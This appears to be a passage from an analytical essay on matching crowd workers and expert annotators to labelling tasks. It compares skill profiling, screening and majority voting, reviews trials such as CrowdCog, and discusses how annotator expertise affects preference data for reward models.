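A profile that is right half the time gives 75%, the same as picking people at random. One that is right 80% of the time gives 84%.

A requester without profiles can also reach 84% by using the majority vote of three random workers, if the workers' mistakes are independent, but this takes three answers per item instead of one.

Profiling workers also costs money, though not much in this case. With a gap of 30 points between the two kinds of worker, three gold items per skill are enough to pick the better of two workers nearly 80% of the time, so two skills require six gold items per worker. If gold items cost the same as ordinary ones, matching becomes cheaper than collecting three votes per item once each worker has done more than three ordinary items, not counting the cost of writing the answer key.

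The comparison looks very different if the specialists have a smaller advantage on their own subject. Suppose each is right 80% of the time on that subject and 70% on the other.

| | Specialists at 90% and 60% | Specialists at 80% and 70% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One random worker | 75% | 75% |
| One worker, profile right 80% of the time | 84% | 78% |
| One worker, profile always right | 90% | 80% |
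| Three random workers, majority vote | 84% | 84% |

Now matching is less accurate than three random votes, even with perfect profiles. The small differences between workers leave little to gain from matching, and they are more expensive to measure, since choosing correctly 80% of the time takes about 26 gold items per skill instead of three. A requester in this position who needs more than 80% accuracy should spend the money on extra answers.

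The requester can also do both. Three workers chosen with profiles that are right 80% of the time would reach 93% by majority vote, if their errors were independent. Profiles can improve the vote itself as well. Manino, Tran-Thanh and Jennings (2016), in *Efficiency of active learning for the allocation of workers*, give the best way to weight independent votes when each worker's accuracy is known:

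weight = log(p/(1 - p))

A worker who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.2, and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.4. Under this rule, six people at 60% must all agree to overrule one specialist at 90%.

### Mistakes that voting makes worse

Some items mislead almost everyone who lacks the right training. Suppose each generalist has a 40% chance of getting a particular yes-or-no item right. A majority vote is right only 35% of the time with three voters, 32% with five, and 15% with 25. The requester pays more for extra answers and gets a worse result, and the growing majority makes the wrong answer look more certain.

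Collecting more answers removes independent mistakes, such as slips of attention, but not a mistake that most workers share, such as relying on an outdated drug guideline. To correct a shared mistake, the requester needs someone with the relevant knowledge. If specialists are right 90% of the time on the misleading item and matching by profile finds a specialist 80% of the time, a single answer from a matched worker is right 80% of the time.

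Real projects contain both kinds of item. Suppose generalists are right 40% of the time on the misleading items, which make up a fifth of the total, and 84% of the time on the rest. Their overall accuracy is still about 75%, the same as the random workers in the table above. But a majority vote of three now gives 82% accuracy, compared with 84% for the random workers. Voting peaks at about 85%, with nine answers per item. After that, extra answers lose more correct labels on the misleading items than they add on the others, and accuracy falls gradually towards 80%.

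A requester who knew which items were misleading could send just those to specialists and use votes for the rest. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) describes one way to look for them. Several language models label the same material, and experts spend their limited time on the cases where the models disagree. Their feedback then goes into the models' instructions. This should catch many ambiguous cases, but it would miss an item on which all the models make the same mistake. Checking a random sample of the items on which the models agree would show roughly how common these shared mistakes are.

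### How many answers should each item get?

The simplest way to collect fewer redundant answers is to stop once the result is settled. Instead of asking three people at once, the requester can ask two and bring in a third only if they disagree. The result is always the same as a majority vote of three. If workers are right 75% of the time, this takes an average of 2.4 answers per item instead of three, about a fifth fewer.

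One might expect a cleverer program, which decides after every answer what to ask next, to save far more. But Karger, Oh and Shah (2011), in *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems*, proved that under certain conditions such adaptive methods can't improve much on a fixed plan. In their model, the number of answers needed per item is proportional to

(1/q) × log(1/error rate)

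where q is the average of (2p - 1)² across the workers. It is 1 if everyone is always right and 0 if everyone is guessing. Adaptive and fixed plans both follow this formula, and can differ only by a constant factor.

The formula also lets us compare redundancy with screening. For Cara, (2p - 1)² is 0.64, and for Dev it is 0.04, so a pool with equal numbers of each has a q of 0.34. Excluding everyone like Dev raises q to 0.64, so the requester needs about half as many answers per item for the same error rate. Perfect matching would raise q by the same amount in a pool of people like Ana and Ben, since on any one item half of them are right 90% of the time and the other half 60%.

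Karger and colleagues' result assumes that workers are strangers who each do one batch and never return, so there is no way to learn who is good and send them more work. The researchers acknowledge that adaptive methods could do significantly better with a fixed pool of identifiable workers, and conclude that this requires a reliable reputation system. Expert networks such as Mercor know who their workers are, or at least who holds the accounts, so this negative result doesn't apply to them directly.

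The other assumption is that all items are equally difficult. Khetan and Oh (2016) dropped it in *Achieving Budget-optimality with Adaptive Schemes in Crowdsourcing*. They define an item's clarity as (2r - 1)², where r is the chance that a perfectly careful worker would answer "yes". If such workers all agree, clarity is 1. If they split 62.5 to 37.5, clarity is 1/16, and the item needs 16 times as many answers as a completely clear one.

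A fixed plan can't tell which items are unclear, so it has to give all of them as many answers as the worst ones need. Khetan and Oh's adaptive method works in rounds:

1. Collect a few answers to every item.
2. Estimate how reliable each worker is, by comparing their answers with everyone else's, and use this to give each item a confidence score.
3. Settle the items whose scores are high enough.
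4. Collect more answers to the others, and repeat.

One simulation split its items equally among these three levels of clarity. The average item then needs 7 times as many answers as a clear one, and the least clear items need 16 times as many, so an adaptive plan should need less than half as many answers as a fixed one. To reach an error rate of 0.2%, the fixed plan needed 360 answers per item and the adaptive plan needed about 180.

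Halving the cost is a big saving, but hardly anyone buys 180 answers per item. The simulation needed that many because 70% of its workers answered at random. The proof also assumes that the program has the exact average clarity of the remaining items, although the simulation used estimates. Most importantly, Khetan and Oh define the right answer as whatever most of the crowd would say, so if 60% of workers fall for a misleading item, their wrong answer counts as right. The method can therefore save money on repeated answers, but it can't correct mistakes that most workers share.

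Manino and colleagues compared a fixed plan with an adaptive one, which collects each new answer for the item whose label is least certain. The plans differed little in one set of simulations, with projects of 20 to 10,000 items and an average of ten answers per item. In another set, with 1,000 items and budgets of two to 20 answers per item, the adaptive plan was more accurate. Both sets include the case of 1,000 items and ten answers per item, so the difference there was presumably small but real. They concluded that fixed plans are less efficient, and *Streaming Bayesian Inference for Crowdsourced Classification* (2019) cites a later proof of this.

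Adaptive assignment probably helps more when the budget is tight. Zhou, Cabreros and Singh (2016), in *Dynamic Task Allocation for Crowdsourcing Settings*, simulated 1,000 workers and 100 questions on two topics. They spent half the budget at random, used the results to estimate which workers were good at which topic, and then chose both the questions and the workers for the rest. This improved accuracy considerably when the budget allowed only about five answers per question. At around 20, random assignment was already so accurate that there was little left to gain. A version that planned the whole second half without updating its estimates sometimes did worse than random assignment.

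A labeling budget can be concentrated on too few items. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) used three collections of emotion labels to test how well a few people's labels predict those of a whole panel. The second extra label on an item improved the predictions only about a third as much as the first. Spreading a fixed budget evenly also beat concentrating it on fewer items at all 15 budget levels tested. This doesn't contradict Khetan and Oh, whose method gives every item some answers before it concentrates on the unclear ones.

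On the other hand, if the requester wants to know how opinion divides, a few answers per item aren't enough. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) simulated how many answers it takes to show that two systems differ. On two datasets about safety and offensiveness, a total of 1,000 answers was sometimes enough when the measure took account of disagreement, but only with 40 to 100 answers per item, and so only 10 to 25 items. An adaptive program that stopped as soon as a majority was clear would collect too few answers per item for this requester.

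### A formula or a recruiter?

All these algorithms calculate their assignments, but expert networks often leave the final choice to a person. A recruiter might form an overall impression from an applicant's test result, interview and past work. A formula could combine the same evidence using fixed weights, such as 50% for the test, 30% for the interview and 20% for past work.

*Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) pooled 17 studies that compared the two approaches. The table gives the average correlation between each approach's predictions and later outcomes.

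| Outcome | Formula | Overall judgement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Promotion | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Students' grades | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic results | 0.47 | 0.46 |

For job performance, someone in the top half of the formula's ranking has about a 65% chance of also performing in the top half, compared with 59% for someone in the top half of a recruiter's ranking. The recruiters knew the jobs and organisations well, and often had more information than the formula used.

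The likely reason is that people are inconsistent. A recruiter might give a lot of weight to the interview for one applicant and to past work for the next. Earlier research found that these adjustments rarely improve predictions, which suggests that few of them reflect real insight. A formula that copies a judge's own average weights usually predicts better than the judge.

The size of the advantage is less certain than its direction. With the strictest statistical corrections, it disappeared for two of the five outcomes, though it never reversed. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues), an older review covering health and behaviour, found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average, but substantially better in fewer than half of the studies. None of this research covered people who label data or write rubrics. It also concerns whom to admit, so it is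 stronger evidence for using formulas to screen people than for using them to assign individual items.

According to Kuncel and colleagues, a recruiter can use a formula even for a new task with no past data, because the weights can come from published research or from the averaged opinions of several experts. An AI company might ask for organic chemists to write stumpers next week, when nobody knows how well interviews predict success at that task. On the correlations that Sackett and colleagues report, a structured interview, a job knowledge test and a work sample would start with fairly similar weights. The weights needn't be precise, because predictions change little unless a weight has the wrong sign.

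This is a good answer to the objection about weights, but it doesn't help if the scores are irrelevant. Kuncel and colleagues argue that jobs change less than people think, and point out that descriptions of a manager's work have been much the same for decades. But work for AI companies can change within a month. A formula that combines a law degree, a pleasant interview and a high approval rate may predict very little about who can write stumpers, whatever the weights. A recruiter looking at the same evidence would have the same problem.

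It would be better to test each applicant on a small sample of the new task, as Outlier's project assessments already do, and the platform could give the result most of the weight. Someone who understands the task still has to choose the sample and mark it. Kuncel and colleagues found nothing wrong with using people for this kind of work, since people are good at gathering information and much less good at combining it. The formula can also include a recruiter's rating as one more score, and after a few weeks of paid work the platform can check whether that rating predicted how well people did the work.

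## Has matching made workers' answers more accurate in trials?

In a live trial on Mechanical Turk, workers gave more accurate answers when a program assigned their tasks than when they chose for themselves. But workers who chose their own tasks after passing an ordinary approval-rate filter, which is a form of screening, were about as accurate as those given assigned tasks. Much of the other evidence, including Jung and Lease's, comes from replaying old answers.

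### Five short tests and four tasks

Hettiachchi, Van Berkel and colleagues (2020) ran the live trial with 574 workers in the US. Their system, CrowdCog, tests general mental abilities instead of knowledge of a particular task, so it can assign work to people with no record on the platform. Three of the researchers also wrote the 2021 survey of task assignment.

Workers take five tests, each lasting a minute or two. In the Stroop test, the word "blue" might appear in green letters, and the worker has to give the colour of the letters. In the flanker test, the worker sees a row of five arrows and has to identify which way the middle one points. The other three tests measure how well workers switch between two questions, remember a letter from three steps earlier and keep track of which squares they have already clicked.

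CrowdCog assigns tasks in four steps:

1. A worker accepts a unit of work for $0.40 and takes two of the tests, chosen at random, for another $0.20 each.
2. A statistical model predicts the worker's accuracy on each task whose relevant tests the worker has completed.
3. The program lists the tasks with a predicted accuracy above 50% and picks one of them at random.
4. The worker answers up to three items. If no task qualifies, the worker still earns the money for the tests and can take more of them in another unit.

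The four tasks were counting malaria-infected cells in an image, spotting objects in paintings, typing out handwriting from George Washington's papers, and judging whether a sentence was positive, negative or neutral. Two of the five groups used CrowdCog, which assigned tasks to one group and recommended them to the other, whose members could ignore the recommendations.

Workers in the other three groups chose their own tasks. One group had no help and no entry requirements. In another, a program called QASCA chose the items after the worker picked a task. The last was open only to workers who had completed at least 1,000 units and had an approval rate of at least 95%.

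The table shows each group's average accuracy. Some tasks gave partial credit, so a worker who counted 18 cells when there were 20 scored 90%.

| Task | Own choice | CrowdCog recommends | CrowdCog assigns | QASCA | Approval filter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentiment | 58.3% | 78.7% | 82.9% | 79.0% | 82.4% |
| Counting cells | 57.8% | 69.9% | 72.9% | 43.4% | 71.7% |
| Objects in paintings | 65.0% | 66.2% | 76.6% | 67.8% | 75.2% |
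| Transcription | 69.5% | 62.4% | 70.3% | Not tested | 84.7% |
| Average of the four | 62.7% | 69.3% | 75.7% | | 78.5% |

Hettiachchi and colleagues summarise the improvement as 5% to 20%. In their own figures, assigning tasks to workers raised accuracy by an average of 13 points over letting them choose freely, with gains from 0.8 points on transcription to 24.6 on sentiment. Recommending tasks raised accuracy by about 7 points on average, but workers who received recommendations did worse on transcription than those who had no help.

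CrowdCog also beat QASCA, but the cell-counting task was a poor test of QASCA. QASCA works with fixed labels, so the researchers had to sort the counts into three ranges, which they think probably explains its low score. On the sentiment task, which suits QASCA, CrowdCog led by only 4 points.

### Was it matching or screening?

The approval filter averaged nearly 3 points more than CrowdCog's assignments. The overall difference was not statistically significant, but the filter was ahead by 14 points on transcription. The trial therefore gives no evidence that CrowdCog improves on ordinary screening when workers already have a record. However, CrowdCog can also assess newcomers, whom the filter excludes.

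CrowdCog's rule for assigning tasks also involves very little matching. Suppose it correctly predicted that Ana would be right on 90% of medical items and 60% of sarcasm items. Both figures are above 50%, so the rule would assign her one of the two tasks at random. It would do the same for Ben, and their average accuracy would be 75%, the same as under random assignment. The rule keeps people away from tasks they would probably do badly, and it screens out anyone who falls below 50% on every task.

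In the assignment group, only 63 of the 239 people who opened a unit (26%) received a task. Of the other 176 people, 156 left after a single unit.

Many of the newcomers who qualified for no task may have just drawn the wrong tests. According to the paper's list of which tests predict which task, predicting transcription requires the switching test, and predicting sentiment requires both the Stroop and flanker tests. The other two tasks, cell counting and paintings, require at least three tests each. Only half of the ten possible pairs of tests could therefore qualify a newcomer for any task, and anyone the program assigned to cell counting or paintings must have come back for at least a second unit. People who come back are presumably more diligent than average, and the free-choice group also included people who would do one unit and leave. This difference alone could explain some of the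 gain on those two tasks.

The researchers also didn't randomly assign individual workers to the five groups. They ran the groups separately, in the same weekday time slot, and barred anyone from joining a second one. The last group to run would have lacked keen workers who had already taken part, and the mix of people on the site may have changed in other ways. The figures for CrowdCog's assignments include answers from people in the recommendation group who took its advice, so those two groups overlap.

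The cost comparison has a similar weakness. Hettiachchi and colleagues found that on every task, combining three answers from workers assigned by CrowdCog was more accurate than combining nine from workers who chose their own tasks. Either option cost about $49 for all 42 items, and two-thirds of CrowdCog's $49 went on the tests. But the approval filter cost nothing extra, so the same $49 would buy nine answers per item from workers who were about as accurate as CrowdCog's. A platform could reduce CrowdCog's costs by reusing test results across many tasks.

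### What the tests predict

CrowdCog grew out of two earlier studies in which everyone did all the tests and all the tasks, so no one was assigned particular tasks. For the first, *Task Routing and Assignment in Crowdsourcing based on Cognitive Abilities*, Goncalves, Feldman and colleagues brought 24 people into a laboratory for up to two hours to take eight tests and do eight kinds of crowd task, such as proofreading, solving riddles and judging which of two buildings was taller. People's average test scores had a correlation of 0.89 with their average task scores.

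An average over eight tasks mostly measures how good someone is overall, which would help a platform tell Cara from Dev but not Ana from Ben. Matching requires predictions about individual tasks, and these were much weaker. When the researchers predicted each person's results using only the other 23 people's data, the correlation averaged 0.35. If scores follow a bell curve, someone predicted to be in the top half for a task has about a 61% chance of scoring in the top half. The predictions were typically off by about 23 percentage points.

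The second study took place on Mechanical Turk, with 102 workers, five tasks and five quick online tests like CrowdCog's. The correlation between average scores fell to 0.47. The researchers then used the data to simulate selecting the half of the workers predicted to do best on each task. On the sentiment task, the selected workers averaged 88%, compared with 84% for all workers.

The replay also shows roughly how much the predictions differed from task to task. If they had measured only general ability, the same 51 workers would have qualified for all five tasks and the other 51 for none. If the predictions for different tasks had been unrelated, about three workers would have qualified for all five and about three for none. In fact, 11 qualified for all five and 18 for none. So workers who qualified for one task tended to qualify for the others, but the predictions still varied somewhat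 between tasks. Matching could use that variation, though some of it is probably prediction error.

### Replaying old answers

A platform could also match workers to tasks using what workers say about themselves, without testing them. *Context-Aware Worker Selection For Efficient Quality Control In Crowdsourcing* (Awwad, 2018) describes a system, CAWS, that does this. CAWS groups past tasks by their wording. For each group, it estimates which details in workers' profiles, such as education, country or interests, are associated with accurate answers. When a new task arrives, CAWS finds the most similar group and selects the workers whose profiles best suit the task.

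Awwad tested CAWS by replaying 400 workers' answers to 926 multiple-choice questions. The main comparison was with a method that first gives every available worker five or ten of the questions to learn which kinds of profile do well. When the requester combined answers from only a few selected workers, the best version of CAWS was up to 15% more accurate than this method. With 36 or more workers, it was only marginally more accurate. Few requesters buy 36 answers to a question, so the gains with few workers matter most in practice.

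Part of that lead may come from how the answers were combined rather than from the choice of workers. According to the thesis, Awwad combined the answers of CAWS's workers by majority vote, but combined the rival's by a more elaborate method that, like Dawid and Skene's, also estimates each worker's accuracy. In another experiment in the thesis, the elaborate method did worse than majority vote when there were fewer than about 21 workers, which is the range in which CAWS had its biggest lead.

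Another weakness is that Awwad had no independent answer key, so the most common answer among at least 280 workers counted as correct. That is probably fine for most questions, but a specialist who correctly disagreed with the majority would have been marked wrong.

Awwad also compared CAWS with choosing workers at random. On easy questions, a modest number of random workers were about as accurate as the selected ones. On hard questions they were much less accurate, even when there were many of them. So selecting workers seems to help most on hard questions. The thesis doesn't compare CAWS with using one group of generally accurate workers for everything, so we can't tell whether the improvement came from matching workers to tasks or from screening out less accurate workers.

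Replays are still common. *Multinomial Subset Routing with Sum-Max Rewards and Operational Constraints* (2026) tests a new way of assigning workers on data from 2010. The data contain 12,863 answers from 677 workers, an average of 19 each, and only 270 workers had given five or more. The researchers divided the items into groups by sorting their ID numbers, so the groups needn't correspond to any skill. They then calculated each worker's accuracy in each group, using the worker's overall accuracy for any group in which the worker had answered nothing. This is a reasonable way to fill gaps, but it adds no information about what a worker is especially good at.

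Replays of stored answers also don't account for workers who leave. In the CrowdCog trial, about two-thirds of the people in the assignment group left after one unit without getting a task. A replay would have counted them all as available.

### Admission in stages

Another approach is to start everyone on easy items and let only those who do well move on to harder ones. In *The Influence of Input Data Complexity on Crowdsourcing Quality* (2020), Tauchmann, Daxenberger and Mieskes tried this for labelling text. In their initial experiments, labels from four workers who had qualified this way agreed with each other more than those from five random workers.

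That would cut the number of answers by a fifth, if agreement is a good guide to accuracy. But people who progress through the same stages may also learn the same mistakes. The scheme also both removes weak workers and gives the others practice. To separate these effects, the researchers could have let a few randomly chosen workers continue after failing a stage. If those workers improved as much as the others, the improvement would be due to practice.

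Requesters also use stages purely for screening. For *Un-Doubling Diffusion* (2025), which is about image generators that draw both meanings of an ambiguous word, 7,765 workers began a five-item training round. The 6,477 who got at least three items right moved on to a 21-item exam. Only 1,138, about 15% of those who had started, reached the pass mark of 18. Matching can add less accuracy after such strict selection, because if every worker is right 95% of the time on a task, no assignment can raise accuracy by more than 5 percentage points.

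### Letting workers choose

Workers know things about themselves that a platform doesn't, so they may be able to do their own matching. Law, Bennett and Horvitz tested this in 2011 in *The Effects of Choice in Routing Relevance Judgments*, with 26 people who judged how relevant web pages were to real search queries. Some participants picked each query from a set of five. Each of the others was given the queries that one of these participants had picked, so easier queries couldn't explain any difference between the groups.

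The choosers rated their own expertise higher, by 0.30 points on a four-point scale before they saw the pages and by 0.41 points afterwards. They also seemed to understand the queries better. Before looking at the pages, everyone wrote down what they thought the searcher wanted. The choosers later revised these guesses for 15% of queries, compared with 29% for the people who had no choice.

However, Law and colleagues didn't check whether the choosers' relevance judgements were more accurate. Jung and Lease later cited the experiment as having found "higher quality work", which is more than it showed. The choosers may have made fewer revisions because they understood the query, or because they were more attached to their guesses about a query they had picked themselves.

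Of the four methods tried on every task in the CrowdCog trial, free choice without an entry filter had the lowest average. People may choose tasks badly, but the two methods with the highest averages also screened out some workers, which could explain much of their lead. Workers followed CrowdCog's recommendations in 61 of 89 units, and they did better than workers who had received no recommendation. But workers had to do well on the tests to get a recommendation, so screening affects this comparison too. A comparison with the other 28 units, in which workers ignored the recommendation, would have been more informative.

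Workers also need to know what a task involves to choose well. *Trade-offs in motivating volunteer effort* (2019) reports a randomised trial on the world's largest crowd-science platform, where volunteers help researchers. The researchers told some volunteers what the project would achieve, and some what kind of work the task required, hoping that people would choose projects that suited them. Both kinds of information made contributions more accurate.

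Because the researchers assigned the information at random, we can be fairly confident that it caused the improvement. We can be less sure that it did so by improving matching. Informed volunteers completed fewer contributions in the same total time, so they spent longer on each one and may have been more careful. A requester who pays by the hour would also have to decide whether the extra accuracy was worth the lost output.

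### Shuffling the assignments

To isolate the effect of matching, a trial would have to use the same kind of workers throughout and change only who gets which task. It could work like this:

1. Screen and test the applicants, and create a skill profile for everyone admitted.
2. Randomly divide the admitted workers into two groups.
3. Use the profiles to work out the best assignment for each group.
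4. Give the first group its assignments as planned. In the second, shuffle the assignments among the workers before sending them out.
5. Compare the two groups' accuracy, and count how many people in each refuse a task or leave.

Both groups would pass the same screening, take the same tests, and do the same mix of tasks for the same pay. If the first group's answers were more accurate by more than chance could explain, matching would be the likely cause.

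Suppose half of a platform's applicants are like Cara, who is right 90% of the time on everything, and half are like Dev, who is right 60% of the time. The platform introduces a "matching" system that turns away everyone like Dev. Accuracy rises from 75% to 90%, and the platform might credit matching with the 15-point gain. In the trial above, everyone admitted would be like Cara, so the matched and shuffled groups would both score 90% and the measured effect of matching would be zero. If half the admitted workers were instead like Ana and half like Ben, the matched group would score 90% and the shuffled group 75%.

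Such a trial needn't be very large if the effect is large. By the usual standards (an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% risk of a false alarm), distinguishing 90% accuracy from 75% takes about 100 answers per group, and distinguishing 80% from 75% takes about 1,100. These figures assume independent answers, and a real trial would need more because answers from the same worker tend to be similar. CrowdCog collected 1,703 answers in total, so a trial of that size could detect a large gain from matching but could easily miss a small one.

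CrowdCog's data may already allow a small version of this test. The program chose at random among the tasks for which a worker had qualified, so some people got their predicted best task and others got a weaker one. Comparing the accuracy of their answers, adjusted for task difficulty, would measure the benefit of matching among people who had all passed the same tests. Only 63 people in the assignment group received a task, so the result would be imprecise.

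No trial from 2025 or 2026 seems to have compared matched and shuffled assignments based on skill profiles. The closest is an online experiment by Freyer, Radbruch and colleagues (2025), *The effect of task (mis)matching and self-selection on intrinsic motivation and performance*. The researchers randomly gave some participants the task they preferred out of two and gave others the one they didn't, while a third group chose for themselves. This separates the effect of getting a preferred task from the effect of choosing it, which the CrowdCog trial couldn't do.

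But Freyer and colleagues' experiment matches people to tasks they like, and Gao and colleagues' results suggest that people aren't always good at the tasks they choose. Researchers could use the same design to test skill profiles by giving some people the task their profile predicts they will do best and others the task it predicts they will do worst.

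## Does matching improve AI feedback and benchmarks?

A wrong label usually spoils one item, but a wrong choice in preference data can change how a reward model scores many other outputs. Sending each comparison to someone who understands it could therefore help more than matching does in ordinary labelling. But most of the evidence that matching helps here comes from simulations, and studies of real specialists and generalists often show that they disagree without showing who is right.

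### The expertise problem

Developers usually fit a reward model as if one person had made all the choices. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) points out that the developers of InstructGPT and two other projects did this, even though workers and researchers disagreed 23% to 37% of the time.

The standard formula for a worker's choice between outputs A and B is

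P(chooses A) = 1/(1 + exp(-β × (value of A - value of B)))

This is the Rasch model's formula with one addition, β, which measures how consistently the worker picks the more valuable output. A worker with a β of 0 chooses at random, and one with a very high β almost never picks the worse output. If the reward model uses the same β for everyone, it gives a physician's opinion of a legal brief as much weight as a lawyer's.

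*The Expertise Problem* (Daniels-Koch and Freedman, 2022) lets β depend on both the judge and the comparison. Ana, for example, would have a high β on medical items and a low one on sarcasm. The expertise problem is to work out whose choices to trust on which comparisons.

To see how much this matters, they trained programs to balance a pole on a moving cart and to make a simulated body walk. Four simulated judges, each reliable on a different part of the task, compared the programs' attempts. The table shows the average scores over five runs.

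| Who judges each comparison | Balancing a pole | Walking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A random judge | 396 | 259 |
| The most reliable judge for that comparison | 756 | 890 |

The gain in walking is too large to be a fluke, but the pole-balancing scores varied so much from run to run that chance could explain the difference.

However, the program had every judge's β for every comparison, and no platform has that information about its workers. Some comparisons also fell outside every judge's speciality, like asking a worker to choose between a medical answer and a legal one. Daniels-Koch and Freedman tried pairing similar attempts so that one judge could assess both. This raised the walking score to 950 but cut the pole-balancing score to 580, possibly because comparing two similar attempts often gives the program little information.

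### Choosing whom to ask

In active teacher selection, the program that learns from the judges also chooses which judge to query. In Freedman and colleagues' main example, a program recommends research papers to a student. Each day it either recommends a paper from one of three conferences or queries one of three professors about which of two kinds of paper is more relevant. It keeps a running estimate of how relevant each kind is, simulates the possible results of each action, and takes the action with the best expected result.

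The researchers ran 20 versions of this problem, 25 times each, for 1,000 simulated days. The program earned more than programs that asked questions for a fixed period and then stopped. It also did better than a version of itself that could decide when to ask but was given a random professor. That version typically failed to identify the best conference.

The program mostly had to learn to avoid two professors who knew almost nothing, so its success is better evidence for screening than for matching. The three professors had β values of 0, 0.01 and 50. The first was guessing. The second would pick the more relevant of two kinds of paper only 52% of the time, even when their relevance differed by 7 points, the largest difference in the researchers' example. The programs with a fixed question period always asked the second professor, and the main comparison didn't include a program that always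 asked the third.

This limitation is common in the field. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the statistics behind these methods, many of them assume that a person's expertise is the same in every context. That assumption fits Cara and Dev but not Ana and Ben. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) is an exception. It gives each judge a separate β for each type of item and chooses the item and the judge together.

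### Why a less consistent judge can be more useful

*Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) explains why the most consistent judge isn't always the best one to ask. A perfectly consistent judge will choose the better of two answers every time, whether it is slightly or vastly better, so the reward model learns which answer is better but not by how much. A judge who sometimes makes mistakes will choose the worse answer fairly often when the two are close in quality and rarely when they are far apart, so the frequency of the mistakes shows the size of the gap.

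The amount that one choice reveals about the size of the gap is β² × p × (1 - p), where p is the judge's chance of picking the better answer. For two answers whose values differ by 1, the formula gives:

| β | Chance of picking the better answer | Information about the gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.42 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.28 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 0.02 |

The most informative judge here is right about 92% of the time. Halving the gap would double the best β, so the program needs a rough estimate of the gap to choose the right judge.

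Barnett and colleagues tested this with 21 simulated judges who compared restaurants on cleanliness, spiciness and vegan options. For each comparison, their program chose the judge whose answer it predicted would most improve its estimates of the judges' tastes. After 100 comparisons, its estimates were more accurate than those of a program that always asked the most consistent judge. The first program began with consistent judges to learn which features the judges liked, then moved to less consistent ones to learn how much they liked each feature.

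The argument depends on mistakes becoming rarer as the gap grows, but real mistakes often don't follow that pattern. A worker who always picks the longer reply will make mistakes no matter how much better the other reply is. The program also has to know each judge's β in advance. A requester who wants to know the size of the gap can more simply ask a good judge how much better one reply is, for example on a five-point scale.

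*Dual Active Learning* suggests that developers shouldn't rely only on lawyers and judges to compare legal answers, but its proof gives little support for this. The proof assumes that people all value the same things and differ only in how consistently they judge, so it can't show that non-lawyers notice anything that lawyers miss.

### Matching in real projects

Some developers match real workers to comparisons. *Cheems* (2025), a project to build Chinese reward models, assigned prompts to 29 professional annotators according to their expertise and past performance. *PLLuM* (2025), a paper on a family of Polish language models, reserved controversial, toxic or adversarial prompts for in-house annotators with extra training in ethics and safety.

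These projects show that matching is practical, but describing a procedure can't show that it improved the model. They also show how slowly evidence about each worker accumulates. An annotator on *Cheems* completed about 40 three-way comparisons a day. If those covered ten subjects equally, the software would get four new results per subject each day, and collecting 100 for each subject would take about five working weeks.

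### Specialists and generalists on the same answers

In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) reanalysed MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons between answers from six AI models. Two crowd workers and two specialists had judged each comparison. Jha focused on the 2,885 comparisons where the two crowd workers agreed with each other and so did the two specialists. The crowd workers and specialists picked opposite winners in 9.2% of these. The share with different verdicts rises to 23.6% when it includes cases where one pair called a tie and the other picked a winner.

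Chance could produce a similar result even if expertise had no effect. Suppose specialists and crowd workers were equally good, and everyone picked the better answer 80% of the time. Among items where the two specialists agreed with each other and the two crowd workers did too, the pairs would still prefer opposite answers about 11% of the time. To rule this out, researchers would need two pairs of specialists per item, and MultiPref has only one. Its specialists also disagreed with each other on half of all items, so their choices reflect a lot of noise or real differences in taste.

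The six models ranked in the same order with either set of judges. Jha warns that this was partly luck. Switching judges typically moved a model's win rate by about 2 percentage points, and on a leaderboard of ten models at least one would change places 86% of the time.

Specialists seem to catch more problems than crowd workers in tasks that depend on a professional skill. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compared experts' and crowd workers' ratings of supportive conversations. In 48% of the conversations where the typical expert found a response dismissive, at least one crowd worker thought it validated the other person's feelings or showed understanding. In one set of conversations, crowd workers found strong signs that the speaker had understood the other person's experience in 50% of cases, compared with 20% for experts. The first result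 is weaker evidence because several people rated each conversation and only one had to disagree with the typical expert, but the second comparison doesn't have that problem.

A platform's label of "expert" may not identify people with the relevant skill. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), people decided whether "they" in a sentence referred to one person or several. Native English speakers on Prolific who said they had expertise in English were right 68.5% of the time, and those who didn't were right 69.0% of the time. Local students of English, who had relevant training but weren't native speakers, were right 80.8% of the time. The researchers think Prolific's description of "English language" expertise didn't make clear that it meant linguistics. Paying extra for the self-declared experts would not have improved accuracy on this task.

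None of this shows what happens to a model trained on specialists' choices instead of generalists'. Jha didn't train a reward model on each set of labels, and calls the effect on training a conjecture.

### What closer contact can do

Some apparent differences in expertise may be differences in supervision. *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (Rosenthal, Hanafi and colleagues, 2025) followed two groups of professional annotators at IBM for about a year. The annotators wrote conversations that test whether a chatbot can find and use the right passages in a collection of documents. Seven worked in-house and could message the researchers directly. The other forty worked for an outside company, and all their questions and feedback went through an intermediary.

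| | In-house | Outside |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Passages used per conversation, pilot | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| Passages used per conversation, main phase | 17.1 | 7.3 |
| Conversations accepted on review | 87% | 69% |
| Time to write a conversation | 60–75 minutes | 30–45 minutes |

In the pilot, the two groups produced equally simple conversations. The researchers then asked both groups for harder ones, and the in-house group improved far more. The in-house conversations had nearly twice as many turns, which explains part of the difference, but they also used more passages per turn.

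The outside group no longer looks faster than the in-house group once we count rejected conversations. Its employer rejected 309 of 800 conversations before the IBM review. If the reviewed conversations were typical, about 42% of the original 800 would have passed both checks. At 30 to 45 minutes per conversation, the outside group would have spent 71 to 106 minutes writing for each one accepted, compared with 69 to 86 minutes for the in-house group.

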